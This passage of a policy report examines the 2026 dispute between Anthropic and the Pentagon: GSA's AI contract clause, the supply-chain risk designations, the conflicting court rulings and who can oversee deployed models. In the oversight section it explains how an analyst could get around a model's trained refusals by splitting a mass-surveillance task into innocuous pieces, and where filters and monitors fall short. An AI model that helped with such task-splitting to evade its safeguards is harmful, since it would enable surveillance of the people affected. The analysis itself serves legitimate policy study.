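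More than 75 comments followed, and they showed that the industry disagreed about who should carry the remaining duties. Nvidia said the rules should not bind a developer of open models that never receives government data. Palantir called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for another company's model, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. BSA wanted to confine the clause to developers of language models, even though OpenAI is one of its members. Each position is reasonable where the company has no control over the problem. But if GSA had granted all the requested exemptions, an agency using an open model on a commercial platform might have had nobody to hold responsible for failures.

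GSA issued the clause at the end of September as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its normal purchasing rules without first completing a formal rulemaking. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that contracting officers could use the clause immediately and that it took effect on 19 October. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* noted that GSA planned to include it in the Multiple Award Schedule update scheduled for 6 November. GSA has yet to hold a formal rulemaking, which will include another round of public comment, and has not announced dates for it.

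The associations got a good deal of what they had asked for between March and October:

| March draft | What the associations wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Irrevocable licence for any lawful government purpose | A narrower licence on commercial terms | The June draft limited the licence to the work in the contract |
| Clause overrides suppliers' own terms | Respect for standard commercial terms | GSA kept the override |
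| Truthful and neutral answers | "Reasonable efforts" | GSA adopted "reasonable efforts" and cut most of the language on neutrality |
| Government tests against undisclosed benchmarks | Shared or widely available test methods | GSA kept the right to run its own tests |
| No cap on the supplier's liability for decommissioning costs | Reliance on existing contract remedies | GSA capped liability at 25% of the affected order |
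| Contractor answers for every provider behind the system | Responsibility only for what a company controls | Duties pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data |

The final clause is harsher than the June draft in one respect. The draft let the government suspend use of a model until the supplier fixed a performance problem, whereas the final text allows suspension "at any time". ADI saw many improvements but said several provisions could still discourage technology companies from selling to the government (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

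This success has limits for national security work because Hegseth's January order did not depend on GSA's clause. Narrowing the licence in GSA's contracts does not remove "any lawful use" from the Pentagon's contracts. A developer could face different rules for the same model depending on which office buys it.

### Whether "predictable" means "weaker"

A company that asks for predictable rules may really want fewer rules, and some of the associations' requests fit that description. BSA asked for permission to use government inputs and outputs to develop and improve its members' products, which would weaken an agency's control over its own information. TechNet objected to requirements for record-keeping tools, calling them costly and duplicative. It may be right about the cost, but removing the requirements would make it harder for an inspector to find out how officials had used a system.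 The rules would become less demanding as well as more predictable.

Other requests would leave the standard as strict as before. A supplier that receives written notice of a failure and time to correct it must still correct it. Defining "neutral" does not have to make the test easier to pass. Publishing benchmarks could weaken the standard, because a company can train a model to pass a known test without making it more reliable. An agency could address this by disclosing what it measures and how it scores answers while keeping the questions secret.

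Civil liberties groups' reactions also suggest that the final clause benefited more than just suppliers. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called it a "significant improvement" and a stronger foundation for protecting government data. The group had worried that officials could use the rules on ideological bias to put political pressure on AI companies, and the final clause reduced that risk by cutting those rules back. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation still found some of the language alarming, because the government can test models for "unsolicited ideological content" without defining the term. Vague rules give officials discretion, so the public can have as much reason as suppliers to want them clarified.

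Some of the surviving duties might also suit commercial buyers. The clause requires suppliers to warn agencies of changes that weaken a model's guardrails. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommended that private companies adopt the clause's combination of notice, access to the replacement model and tests run by the buyer. That is one blogger's opinion, but it counts against the claim that terms written for the government have no place in a commercial contract.

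The associations' proposals do much less to limit what agencies can do than to protect suppliers. A contract can have clear definitions, fair notice and a cap on liability and still let an agency analyse purchased data about millions of Americans. SIIA praised a memorandum that set limits on agencies, but the March letter and the main requests on the GSA clause concerned how the government treats its suppliers.

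## Whether the government may penalise a supplier that refuses its terms

Everyone in the dispute accepts that the Pentagon may stop buying Claude. Anthropic offered to help it switch suppliers, and the trade associations' March letter recommended ordinary procurement procedures. The parties disagree about whether the government may also keep other customers from buying Claude. A supplier that the Pentagon drops loses one customer. If the Pentagon can make it lose many more, other suppliers have a reason to accept terms they would otherwise refuse.

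Declining to buy from a supplier and penalising it are hard to separate in practice, because the Pentagon used Claude mainly through contractors such as Palantir. Ending only its own contract with Anthropic would have left Claude in those contractors' products. A decision not to buy Claude can therefore include barring contractors from using it in their work for the Pentagon, but not in their other work.

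### The legal tools

The government's simplest tool is to end the contract. It can usually terminate for convenience when that is in its interest, and a supplier that sues must generally prove bad faith or an abuse of discretion. However, the Supreme Court held in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996) that the First Amendment bars an agency from ending a contract to punish a contractor for speaking on a matter of public concern, unless the agency's interests as a customer outweigh the contractor's right to speak.

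The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Congress wrote the first, section 3252 of title 10, in 2010 because it feared attacks on the Pentagon's computer systems. The law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it or "otherwise subvert" it. To exclude a supplier, the defense secretary must consult procurement officials and determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The secretary must also tell congressional committees which alternatives the department considered. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

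The second statute, section 4713 of title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Any agency head can use it. It covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may sabotage an information-technology product, maliciously add a function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product so as to deny or disrupt its use. The agency must again find that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure would be enough. It must first give the supplier notice and a chance to respond, unless urgent national security needs justify acting immediately and hearing the supplier afterwards. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review the exclusion.

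Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have forced a sale instead of preventing one. Under the act, the president can require a company to accept and prioritise contracts considered necessary or appropriate for national defence, if the company can perform them. The regulations let a company reject an order if the customer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale, or if the company does not supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that it did not supply Claude for the two excluded uses, and the Pentagon could have argued that it was asking for the same model under a different contract. The government never invoked the act against Anthropic, so no court had to decide between these arguments.

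On 27 February Trump and Hegseth also announced bans of their own on social media, which reached further than either designation:

| Measure | What the company cannot sell | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Ending a contract | Whatever the contract covered | The agency that ended it |
| Section 3252 designation | Products and services for national security systems | The Pentagon, directly or through contractors |
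| Section 4713 designation | The information technology named in the agency's decision | That agency, directly or through contractors |
| Defense Production Act order | No ban: the company must sell, and may have to serve the government first | Not applicable |
| Trump's directive | Any Anthropic technology | Every federal agency |
| Hegseth's public order | Anything at all | Every company that does business with the military |

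Hegseth's order would have stopped a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customers' emails. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised the order.

### How the Pentagon removed Claude

The formal paperwork followed the announcement. Emil Michael, who was still negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page risk assessment on 2 March, and Hegseth made the designations the next day. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products and extended the ban to its contractors' work. In September the Pentagon said it had stopped using the products, including in Palantir's Maven Smart System.

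Civilian agencies moved faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, the Treasury announced it was ending all use of it, and the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders.

Other officials seemed less alarmed. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. In April the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Either step is hard to reconcile with a belief that the company might sabotage military systems, though officials could still have found its terms unacceptable.

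### The rulings from March to October

Anthropic brought two cases on 9 March because designations under the two statutes are challenged in different courts. It challenged the section 3252 designation and the two announcements in federal court in San Francisco, and the section 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit.

Judge Rita Lin ruled first, in San Francisco. On 26 March she issued a preliminary injunction blocking the measures before her while the case continued. The order did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude or prevent it from lawfully moving to other suppliers. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency suspension.

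On 8 April three D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, they reasoned that Anthropic faced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", whereas a suspension would involve judges in how the Pentagon secured AI during a war. They expedited the case without deciding it. MeriTalk reported that the two rulings together left Anthropic excluded from Pentagon contracts but free to work with other agencies.

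Lin gave her full decision on 27 August in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and misused section 3252. She ruled against Anthropic on its claim that Trump had no power to order agencies to stop using its products, because the company had not shown that he exceeded his constitutional authority.

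Lin read section 3252 as aimed at covert acts, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. Michael had warned in his assessment that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not rebut this. The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides whether to install it.

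She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Michael had written the risk assessment in place of the under secretary for intelligence. Hegseth's identical letters to six congressional committees did not discuss less intrusive alternatives.

Lin relied heavily on officials' words in finding retaliation. Michael wrote in the assessment that the risk had grown when Anthropic began engaging in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth had denounced the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric". Lin concluded that the officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic.

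On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into the model, and these had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once. The majority added that a recent dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed.

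On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to the rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and such rehearings are rare. The court appears to have issued no public ruling on the request as of early December, so the September decision stands.

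### Why the two courts disagreed

The difference comes partly from the wording of the statutes. A supplier that openly limits its product may count as "any person" who can "manipulate" it under one statute without being an "adversary" who would "subvert" it under the other. A single court could therefore have upheld one designation and struck down the other.

The judges also reviewed measures of different breadth. The D.C. Circuit considered only Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, while Lin also considered a government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. These additional measures made the national security justification harder to accept. Lin reasoned that the government had acted as a sovereign punishing a critic rather than as a customer managing a contract. Courts give the government more latitude when it acts as a customer, but she held that Anthropic would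 win under that standard too.

Neither difference fully explains why the judges drew opposite conclusions about free speech from the same events. Katsas pointed out, in a passage quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), that Anthropic had advocated limits on AI since its founding. The Pentagon still gave it a $200 million contract in July 2025 and acted against it only after it finally refused the "all lawful uses" clause. Lin observed that Anthropic's usage limits had been in place for two years without complaint, and that officials first raised a supply-chain risk after the dispute became public.

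The timing cannot settle which of them is right, because Anthropic gave its final refusal in a public statement. Michael's assessment supports both readings, since it lists both the company's contract terms and its conduct in the press. The burden of proof matters a lot when motives are mixed like this. Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the exclusion. Lin required it to show that speech was a substantial motive, and then required the government to prove that it would have done the same without the speech.

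The courts also disagreed about how much doubt the Pentagon could reasonably have. Lin noted that when Claude's restrictions interfered with work at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. She also noted that before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the overseas operation. The D.C. Circuit majority deferred more to the Pentagon's judgment of such risks.

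On due process, Lin held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the designation, because the government had shown no urgency. The majority accepted prompt notice followed by an opportunity to contest the decision. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports Anthropic's objection that the Pentagon had banned contractors from using Claude while requiring the company to keep supplying it for up to six months. The six-month requirement weakens the claim of urgency, although the military may have needed the time to replace a tool it was using in a war.

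The government has a good argument on the practical problem. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, filed the only brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. The government also argued that its ordinary powers did not deal adequately with Anthropic as a subcontractor. Lin answered that the rules for debarment, the usual way of excluding a company from federal work, restrict subcontracts above $45,000. But they exempt commercial off-the-shelf products, which might include Claude. The Pentagon could instead have specified in its contracts which models contractors may use in its work, and it does not seem to have explained why that would have been inadequate.

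### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have struck down the exclusion because the statute did not authorise it, so she did not decide whether it violated the First Amendment. She disagreed with the majority about whether section 4713 requires bad intent.

The majority relied on dictionary definitions, taking "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow something. On that reading, a supplier can be a risk because of "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". The statute's wording gives this some support, since "maliciously" applies only to adding an unwanted function and not to the other acts listed.

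CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) sets out Henderson's reply. She applied the same rules of interpretation to the whole list of acts, considered the legislative history, and concluded that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who subvert products through deception. A company that publishes its limits and negotiates them with the customer is not deceiving anyone.

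Henderson also objected to the consequences of the majority's definition. Under it, a contractor willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon considers unreasonable becomes, in her words, "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. The same reasoning could apply to ordinary software that stops working when its licence expires, because the seller has arranged to deny its use. An agency would still have to find the exclusion necessary and rule out milder measures, but under the majority's approach courts would defer heavily to those findings.

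Her reading does not solve the problem that an honest refusal can disrupt an operation as badly as a hidden one. But the Pentagon can test for a disclosed restriction and choose another product, which it cannot do with a defect it doesn't know about. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described different threats. If Congress wants to let agencies exclude suppliers over openly stated terms, it could write that power into the statute and limit it to the agency's own systems.

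### What companies and industry groups told the courts

Industry groups supported Anthropic in both courts. TechNet, SIIA, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Information Technology Industry Council filed a joint brief in the D.C. Circuit. So did ACT, which represents app developers, and the Freedom Economy Business Association, joined by a group of investors. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, signed a brief with free-speech organisations in the D.C. Circuit and joined the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) in California.

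In a brief that Lin quoted at length, trade associations representing government contractors reported terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and a "compliance crisis", because companies did not know which rules applied if Claude had helped to produce something already built into their products. They also feared that the government could treat their members the same way without prior "findings or process". The passages Lin quoted are about fair procedure and the disruption to contractors, and do not address whether the Pentagon may insist on "any lawful use" or what it should do if a component refuses a lawful task.

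After the September ruling, CCIA made the broader argument that the court had turned a protection against foreign espionage into a "potentially coercive mechanism for federal procurement" and had weakened companies' freedom to set commercial terms. CCIA has an interest in a narrow reading of the statute because its members sell to the government, but its criticism of the definition is sound. The majority's test does not distinguish between a spy and a supplier with a restrictive licence.

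Microsoft filed its brief in the California case, supporting a temporary order against the designation. Such an order would have protected contractors for a time without settling how far the Pentagon's power extends. The D.C. Circuit docket lists no brief from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google or any other leading developer in its own name. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed in both courts in a personal capacity. The docket does not show whether a company that did not file agrees with the government, prefers to act through its trade association or fears becoming the next target.

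### Whether the penalties changed other suppliers' behaviour

The best evidence concerns Anthropic's customers. Before Lin's injunction, defence contractors began to assess their reliance on Claude, and many looked for ways to end it. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with questions and doubts. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model for non-military work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic supplied this evidence, but the government did not dispute what contractors had done, and Lin's August order relied on the evidence.

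Anthropic forecast that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers by 50–100% and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government pointed to press reports from April and June that the company's revenue was growing. Lin gave the reports little weight because her injunction had already blocked most of the measures. But the section 4713 exclusion remained in force, so the reported growth suggests that losing Pentagon work alone did not cripple Anthropic. Hegseth's wider order lasted only a month, which was too short to test the forecast.

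It is much less clear whether the penalties made rival developers accept terms they would otherwise have refused. Eight companies had agreed to lawful use by 1 May, but two of them, OpenAI (for GenAI.mil) and xAI, had already accepted such terms in February. At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. He had an interest in saying so, but OpenAI's and xAI's decisions are consistent with what he said.

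The spring agreements are more suggestive because Google and Nvidia, having seen what happened to Anthropic, reportedly accepted fewer limits than OpenAI had. They might have done so out of fear, to win business or because they had never wanted strict limits. No developer appears to have said publicly that it dropped a restriction because of the designation, and a company that had done so would have little reason to admit it.

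The warnings about a chilling effect are therefore mostly predictions. Employees of other AI companies told Lin that the measures would discourage professional debate, and trade associations said their members feared similar treatment. Both groups criticised the government in public, so the penalties did not silence the whole industry. But the employees spoke only for themselves and the companies spoke through associations, as they might if they feared retaliation.

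Draft contracts from before and after 27 February would be better evidence, particularly if they showed a developer dropping a limit it had insisted on. The designation's effect on agreements signed since June will be harder to isolate, because the termination rule in NSPM-11 gave every supplier another reason to comply.

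## Whether a supplier can see and limit use after deployment

A contractual limit on how officials use a model protects people only if somebody notices when they break it. The supplier usually can't see violations on a classified network, which has no connection to the public internet and is open only to people with a security clearance and a work reason to use it. A developer typically hands a finished model to the agency or to a contractor such as Palantir, which runs it on machines the developer cannot reach. How much the developer can see after that depends mainly on who operates the software around the model.

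### What companies say about their access

The most detailed account comes from Anthropic's lawsuits, because the company had to answer the accusation that it might switch Claude off during an operation. Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, described the arrangements in a sworn declaration. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts and has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy there. A deployed model is also static, so Anthropic cannot patch it as a software company would and has to train a complete replacement.

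Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit in April, quotes evidence that Claude has "no back door or remote kill switch". Anthropic can influence Claude's behavior in military use only before the Pentagon deploys it. The company also offered to state in the contract that it had no veto over operations.

Anthropic had a motive to play down its control, but the government had just as strong a motive to contradict the evidence and instead changed its own account. On 17 March Emil Michael swore that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he filed a second declaration that dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. In the D.C. Circuit he argued that Anthropic could still affect its models after delivery, and mentioned engineers with security clearances. Anthropic replied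 that those engineers can get access only from the Pentagon and work under its supervision.

Michael says Anthropic suggested he call whenever he needed an exception to a red line, which the company disputes. Under that arrangement, Anthropic would have learned of a forbidden use only when the customer called to ask about it.

OpenAI says it has far more control because it runs its models and their filters in its own cloud deployment. Its motive was the opposite of Anthropic's, since it wanted to reassure employees and customers that its safeguards were real. Both companies may be telling the truth, because they describe different arrangements. But OpenAI's statements are not sworn, and its announcement of the agreement described a plan, since its tools were not yet running on classified networks.

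Google and Nvidia do not appear to have said publicly what they can see in a classified deployment.

### One request, followed through every check

Suppose a military intelligence agency has bought a year of location records for 200,000 phones in an American city. An analyst on a classified network asks a language model to identify each phone's owner and work out where they live, work and worship. The agency's leaders have approved the project. They believe it is lawful because anyone could buy the data, and no statute clearly says otherwise. The model supplier's contract forbids mass domestic surveillance.

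| Check | Who can see the request | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The analyst, who sees the model refuse | Nobody in person; the refusal is automatic |
| Filter | Whoever receives its alerts | Whoever controls its settings |
| Usage logs | Agency staff with permission to read them | Nobody directly; a reader can alert a superior |
| Cleared supplier staff | They see what the agency shows them | Nobody at the supplier, unless it controls the software |
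| Agency lawyers | They see it if somebody asks for advice | The agency head, on their advice |
| Inspector general | Investigators, usually afterwards | Nobody directly; investigators can recommend a halt |
| Congress | Intelligence committees, if the agency tells them | Congress, by passing a law or withholding money |

**Trained refusals.** Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the D.C. Circuit that the company trains Claude to respect values such as "individual privacy and political freedom". A model trained this way might well refuse if an analyst asked it to identify the owners of 200,000 Americans' phones from location records. But the analyst can split the job into ordinary tasks. Finding where a phone is overnight is routine mapping, and matching addresses to names is clerical work. Neither request reveals that the phones belong to Americans or how many there are. The analyst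 could also ask the model to write a short program and run it separately, so the model never handles the records.

The commercial version of Claude has filters that can sometimes intervene as a request arrives. Claude Gov, the government version, has a more limited monitor that records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. OpenAI's filters could in principle block a request if they recognised it and the Pentagon accepted that the filters may block lawful work.

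Even an accurate filter needs people to check its alerts. An agency's staff might send 100,000 requests a day, ten of which break the contract. A filter that caught nine of the ten and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would produce about 1,000 false alarms a day. Blocking every flagged request would interrupt a lot of legitimate work, but if the filter only raised alerts, someone with a clearance would have to sort through them.

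Usage logs show what the analyst asked and in what order, so someone who read them carefully could piece together a job that the filter had missed. But here the readers work for the agency that approved the project, and they may not know what the supplier's contract forbids. If the analyst had acted without permission, the logs would probably be enough to end the project. The supplier might receive only billing data, which could show that somebody had run a very large job but not what it was for.

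A supplier's engineer who has a security clearance and works alongside the analysts might hear about the project. But the engineer could not simply report it to head office, because giving classified information to people without clearance can be a crime. A cleared executive might be able to hear the complaint if the agency agreed that the executive needed to know. The engineer could also go to an inspector general. Federal law protects contractors' employees who report illegality or abuse of authority to an inspector general, but it is less clear whether the law would protect those who report that an agency broke a supplier's usage terms.

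Agency lawyers would ask whether the project complied with the Privacy Act and with the agency's procedures for handling information about Americans. They might approve the project but tell the analyst to leave out places of worship, because the act limits records of how people exercise First Amendment rights. A contract term that names purchased data, as OpenAI's March amendment does, would give them another reason to object, but only if they had read the supplier's contract, which a different office probably negotiated.

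An inspector general can demand the logs, purchase records and legal advice, and so could see the whole job. Investigators do not answer to the official who approved it, but they usually arrive after the work is done and can only recommend changes. On national security grounds, the defense secretary can block the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating intelligence matters, although Congress must then be told. A president can also dismiss inspectors general. Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025, including the Pentagon's.

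The law requires agencies to keep Congress's intelligence committees informed of their activities, but in practice the committees depend on each agency to judge what is worth reporting. An agency that used a model it already had to analyse data it already owned might not think it had anything new to report. Members who did find out could question officials in closed session and try to cut the funding, but they could not easily build public support while the project was secret.

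### When influence itself counts as a risk

Only two of these checks, the trained refusal and a supplier-controlled filter, can work without someone in government deciding to act. Both have become harder to keep since June.

Anthropic argued that it was no threat because it could influence Claude only before deployment, but the appeals court considered that influence enough to pose a threat. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's finding that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop Claude from doing work the department considered authorised.

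The Pentagon tests each model before using it, which helps but cannot remove the worry. Testers can try thousands of prompts without trying the one an officer will type during an operation, and the same prompt can produce different answers. Nor can the supplier promise that the model will behave as trained when an analyst rewords a request. This unpredictability is common to the whole industry. In the California case the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model, and Judge Rita Lin noted that many defence software suppliers could slip an unwanted function into an update.

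The appeals court ruling does not ban models trained to refuse some requests, and agencies may still buy them. But the majority said the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*), so a supplier can keep those refusals only as long as its government customer accepts them.

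NSPM-11 bars suppliers from being able to block or disable a system. The Next Web took this to mean that a developer cannot withdraw a deployed model on its own, even if it has safety concerns about how the military is using it. Anthropic's arrangement seems to satisfy the part about disabling, since the company hands over a fixed copy and keeps no access. A developer that runs live filters in its own cloud, as OpenAI describes, would find it harder to comply.

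In practice the rule favours arrangements in which the supplier sees very little, but its wording does not require this, because reading a log does not prevent, disable, degrade or modify anything. An agency could let a supplier's cleared staff read a sample of the logs without letting them interrupt the work. No published term clearly provides for this, though the redacted part of OpenAI's contract might.

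### Claude in Maven and the Minab strike

The war with Iran began on 28 February, the day after Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation. Claude was reportedly still available to the military through Palantir's Maven Smart System, which helps staff identify and prioritise targets. During the war, an American strike hit a school in Minab, Iran. Amnesty International said the strike killed 156 people, including 120 children, and called it unlawful. Human Rights Watch said investigators should examine it as a possible war crime.

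AI's role is not publicly known. Newsweek wrote in November that the Pentagon had not released its findings, and that press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir has said there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

Amodei said in June that he did not know whether the military had used Claude in the strike. His statement is consistent with the sworn evidence that Anthropic cannot see prompts, but it is not evidence for or against Claude's involvement. An investigator would need Maven's records to establish what staff asked, which images and target lists the model received, what it returned and who checked the result. Anthropic could run the same prompts through its own copy of the model only if it were given them.

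Amodei said that such a use would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines, so better enforcement of them would not have prevented the strike. The case is more relevant to reliability. Anthropic refuses to let Claude run fully autonomous weapons because Claude makes too many mistakes, but the company may never learn of the mistakes Claude makes in the military work it does allow. If it doesn't, it cannot correct them in the next version or warn other customers. The Pentagon could fix this without giving up any authority by telling cleared staff at the developer when a model has contributed to a serious error.

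### How Microsoft found out about an Israeli unit's use

In 2025, Microsoft investigated an Israeli military customer that kept its data on Azure, the commercial cloud that Microsoft runs and can switch off. This control gave Microsoft an advantage that Anthropic lacked, but Microsoft still learned from journalists how the customer was using Azure.

In May 2025, after press reports and employee protests, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It had interviewed staff, examined documents and hired an outside firm to help. It also acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

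On 6 August The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing enormous numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. The reports drew on leaked Microsoft documents and on sources in both the company and Israeli intelligence. Microsoft ordered a second review, this time led by outside lawyers.

On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report. He said the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry because "we do not provide technology to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians". Microsoft's privacy commitments barred the reviewers from opening the customer's files, so they relied on the company's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and messages.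 These showed the ministry's use of AI services and how much storage it was using in the Netherlands. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain.

The records were therefore good enough to support an accusation after it was made, but they had not led Microsoft to act earlier. The Guardian reported that the customer moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August story, before Microsoft acted, and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft could end its own part in the project but could not stop the customer from continuing it.

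A supplier would find it harder to do the same to an American agency on a classified network. Sources who spoke to reporters would risk prosecution, the supplier might have few or no usage records, and NSPM-11 directs agencies not to let any company have the ability to cut them off.

### Which limits need an overseer with access

A supplier can enforce a limit on its own before delivery or by withholding its work. It can decline a contract, refuse to build a version that runs on a drone, or withhold its next model. Withholding the next model is a real penalty when deployed models don't change and new ones improve quickly, though the supplier may lose its contract.

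A supplier can also train a model to refuse requests that are dangerous regardless of who makes them. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic has disabled Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. A determined user may still get around such a refusal, but the model has a fair chance of recognising a request for help with these weapons. A request to sort map coordinates is harder to judge because it does not show what the coordinates are for.

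Whether a use crosses either of Anthropic's two red lines depends mostly on facts outside the prompt. Surveillance is domestic and on a mass scale depending on whose records the agency holds and how many people they cover. To tell whether a weapon is fully autonomous, a reviewer must know what happens between the model's answer and the shot, including whether an officer had time to disagree. OpenAI's ban on "intentional" domestic surveillance also depends on the agency's purpose. To check compliance, somebody has to compare the logs with the purchase records, the targeting files and the contract.

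That overseer needs a clearance, the right to open records without permission from the office under review, and enough technical knowledge to recognise a task that an analyst has split into harmless-looking parts. An inspector general with specialist staff comes closest today. The supplier is a poor candidate because it has a commercial interest in the contract and a weak claim to see military plans. But it needs to know whether officials have kept to its terms, because it cannot use a right to terminate for breach if it never learns of the breach. An inspector general could tell the supplier whether officials had complied without describing any operation. No agreement made public so far appears to provide for this.

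## Whether Congress should write the limits into law

A new statute would affect every supplier at once. Most of the Pentagon's AI suppliers have agreed to let it use their models for any lawful purpose, so if Congress outlawed a use, those contracts would no longer cover it. Suppliers could then refuse requests for that use without renegotiating or breaching their contracts. Several members of Congress, most of them Democrats, proposed such limits in 2026, but they disagreed about which uses to forbid and how Congress would learn of violations.

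### How far the proposals have got

Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan introduced the AI Guardrails Act (S. 4113). Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York followed on 2 June with the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026 (S. 4656). On 8 June, Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act of 2026 (S. 4697), and Coons introduced a bill with Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona and Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia proposed another.

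Such limits are most likely to become law as part of the NDAA, which Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold describe in *The NDAA* (2026) as one of the few bills Congress must pass every year. The Senate committee approved its version, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), by 18 votes to 9 in a closed session on 10 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that the committee's language on military AI largely followed the Coons–Reed bill and borrowed substantially from Kelly and Subramanyam's.

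The committee's bill then stalled when a vote to begin debate in the full Senate failed on 14 July, 50 to 46, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Such votes need 60 in favour. The House passed its own bill on 22 July, and on 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated from the two versions. The House posted it as the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The package also covers the State Department, water projects and forests, so members may vote for it without supporting its AI provisions.

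The bill is not yet law. Myers (2026) was still describing a draft on 9 December in *Congress is putting Iran war and counter-cartel oversight, and more, into law*. Both chambers must pass the bill before the president can sign it. Negotiators can change or drop anything in either version, so a limit the Senate committee approved in June may not be in the final bill.

### Domestic surveillance

The proposals differ most on purchased data. Suppose again that a military intelligence agency wants a model to identify the owners of 200,000 phones in an American city, using location records the agency has bought.

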